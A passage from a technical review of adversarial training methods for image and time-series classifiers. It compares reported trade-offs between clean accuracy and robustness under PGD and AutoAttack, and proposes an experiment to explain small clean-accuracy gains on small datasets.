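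*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which uses adversarial samples to raise clean accuracy. AdvProp changes batch normalisation, a step in which a network subtracts the mean of its internal values and divides by their standard deviation. Normally, the clean and adversarial samples in a batch share one mean and one standard deviation. If an internal value averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, the shared mean in an evenly mixed batch is 1, which matches neither group.

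AdvProp normalises clean and adversarial samples separately but shares the network's other weights between them. After training, the network uses only the clean statistics. On ImageNet this gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training, so a network can learn features from adversarial samples that help with ordinary images. This doesn't show that a network can become robust without losing clean accuracy, because AdvProp is designed to improve clean accuracy and uses separate statistics for the two kinds of input.

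### A penalty on the gradient instead of added samples

A training method without altered samples can show whether the samples themselves are to blame for the loss. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* describes one that trains on ordinary images and minimises

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

where g is the loss gradient and σ = 0.225 adjusts for the scaling of the pixels. Apart from the constants, the penalty is the amount by which an FGSM step would raise the loss if the loss were linear. The network therefore learns to limit the effect of an attack that training never carries out.

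The table compares this penalty with three-step PGD training on ImageNet. All the networks are Swin Transformers, a recent design for images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 2/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
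| PGD, 3 steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points, and PGD training lowered it by 7.0. The penalised network was not trained on any altered samples, so mixing two kinds of data cannot explain its drop in accuracy. Making the network less sensitive to small changes was enough to reduce clean accuracy, which is expected if ordinary networks rely on weak features. But a general failure to generalise could produce the same result.

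The penalty depends on the network having smooth activation functions (the functions applied between layers), and the usual one, ReLU, has a sharp corner at zero. A ResNet-50 trained with ReLU and the penalty lost clean accuracy rapidly and gained almost no robustness. With a smooth function, the same network did about as well with the penalty as with PGD training. Anyone trying the penalty on the ResNets common in time-series work would probably have to replace ReLU first.

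### Trade-off methods in 2026

Several methods from 2026 treat training examples differently according to how close they are to the decision boundary. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines boundary images as those that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with only a tenth of the usual budget. In PGD training on CIFAR-10, varying the perturbation on these images had almost no effect on robustness, and a suitable small perturbation raised clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation on all the other images, however, severely weakened robustness.

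Their method, RAAT, gives boundary images a small fixed perturbation. It also makes two augmented versions of each image and attacks both. It then trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of the two attacked versions matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Network | PGD training | TRADES | RAAT |
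|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 79.7% / 47.6% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 85.4% / 51.9% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 55.4% / 24.5% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 60.0% / 27.3% | 59.5% / 27.7% | 59.9% / 27.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 46.3% / 17.1% | 46.8% / 16.6% | 46.8% / 17.9% |
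| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 47.8% / 20.0% | 51.1% / 20.0% | 49.3% / 21.3% |

RAAT improved both clean and robust accuracy over PGD training in most cases, typically by about a point. Most of the loss in clean accuracy remains, as ordinary training reaches well over 90% on CIFAR-10.

*Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off between natural accuracy* (Mirsadeghi, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach. The method attacks every image in a batch, then trains only on the examples with the smallest margin between the two most likely classes. The table gives averages over several datasets and two networks.

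| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | With selection: clean | With selection: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.7% | 0.4% | – | – |
| PGD training | 53.5% | 24.7% | 56.2% | 26.4% |
| TRADES | 50.6% | 23.9% | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Selection reduced the average loss in clean accuracy from 7.2 points to 4.5 under PGD training, but the results varied by dataset. With TRADES and a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose by 5.9 points on SVHN, while the same network became less robust on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 that trained on half of each batch had 69.4% clean accuracy and 35.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, far below the 82.9% and 46.7% that Wang and colleagues obtained from plain PGD training.

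The low figures suggest that the networks in Mirsadeghi's tests had learned less than they could. If so, selection may have sped up learning more than it improved the final balance between clean accuracy and robustness. At the last checkpoint, PGD training averaged 26.2% accuracy under AutoAttack both with and without selection. Training with selection also takes slightly longer than plain PGD training, because it attacks the whole batch before discarding part of it.

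Attacking fewer images would save more time. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's scores for each image with its scores for an augmented copy, and divides the difference by how much the pixels changed. It applies PGD perturbations only to the 20% or 30% of images with the highest ratios and leaves the rest of the batch clean. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 50-step PGD.

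| Dataset | Ordinary | PGD on all images | PGD on a random 30% | PGD on the selected 30% | PGD on the selected 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% / 0.3% | 98.7% / 93.9% | 97.4% / 91.7% | 98.9% / 93.7% | 98.8% / 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% / 0.0% | 73.9% / 36.1% | 72.8% / 31.0% | 76.8% / 37.9% | 74.4% / 38.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.5% / 0.0% | 43.5% / 14.2% | 42.1% / 8.7% | 49.2% / 18.7% | 47.6% / 18.3% |
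| Tiny-ImageNet | 44.5% / 0.0% | 37.2% / 8.8% | 30.8% / 7.8% | 40.7% / 13.7% | 38.7% / 12.9% |

At 30%, selection beat the random control on every dataset by both measures, which shows that the choice of images matters. On the three colour datasets, selection also beat PGD training on all images, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took about half the time.

These results warrant caution, though. The ordinary network's 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about ten points below that of the ordinary networks of Mądry and Yang, so these networks also seem undertrained. Random selection gave lower clean accuracy than perturbing every image, whereas Tsipras and colleagues found that clean samples in each batch usually helped. Asante and colleagues also tested only with PGD. A network trained mostly on clean images might mask its gradients, and testing with AutoAttack or transferred samples would help rule this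 out.

### Small clean gains on small time-series datasets

These image results differ from those of the 2019 time-series study, where Out-Sign-Grad raised average clean accuracy by 1.1 points. One likely reason is the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss. The eight time-series datasets have only 23 to 896 training series, so they may be small enough for adversarial samples to help.

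The results across datasets support this only weakly. The largest gains, of nearly three points, came on InsectWingbeatSound and 50Words, which have 20 and 9 training series per class. UWaveGestureLibrary Y has 112 per class and gained 0.4 points. But Adiac has about 11 per class and gained only half a point.

Scarce data can also make augmentation harmful, as in the regression example, so a small training set alone is not evidence that augmentation will help. It helps only if the alterations match differences that the classifier should ignore. This could explain why Rand-Grad lowered clean accuracy on the same small datasets with the same step size. Its jagged samples may also have shifted the normalisation statistics away from those of real series.

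Another possible explanation is that Out-Sign-Grad training required too little robustness to lower clean accuracy. It keeps the original series in the training set, as half-clean batches do, and its fixed samples do not become harder as the network learns. PGD training on Character Trajectories, which produced white-box robustness, lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. If networks trained with Out-Sign-Grad still rely on weak features that a new attack could reverse, they would keep the clean accuracy those features provide.

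The arguments about class distance and network size are harder to apply. A ResNet has ample capacity for a few hundred series, so its size should not force a loss of clean accuracy. Classes in some UCR datasets are very close together, as Belkhouja and Doppa found for Chlorine Concentration, but nobody has reported the distances for all eight datasets in the 2019 study.

An experiment on UWaveGestureLibrary X could separate the effect of scarce data from that of weak robustness. One would train networks on 100, 200, 400 and all 896 series, with and without Out-Sign-Grad samples, repeat each run with several random seeds, and attack every network with PGD on its own gradients. If scarce data explains the gain in clean accuracy, the gain should shrink as the training set grows. If the samples don't lower clean accuracy because they provide little robustness, networks trained with them should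 be about as accurate under PGD as networks trained only on the original series.
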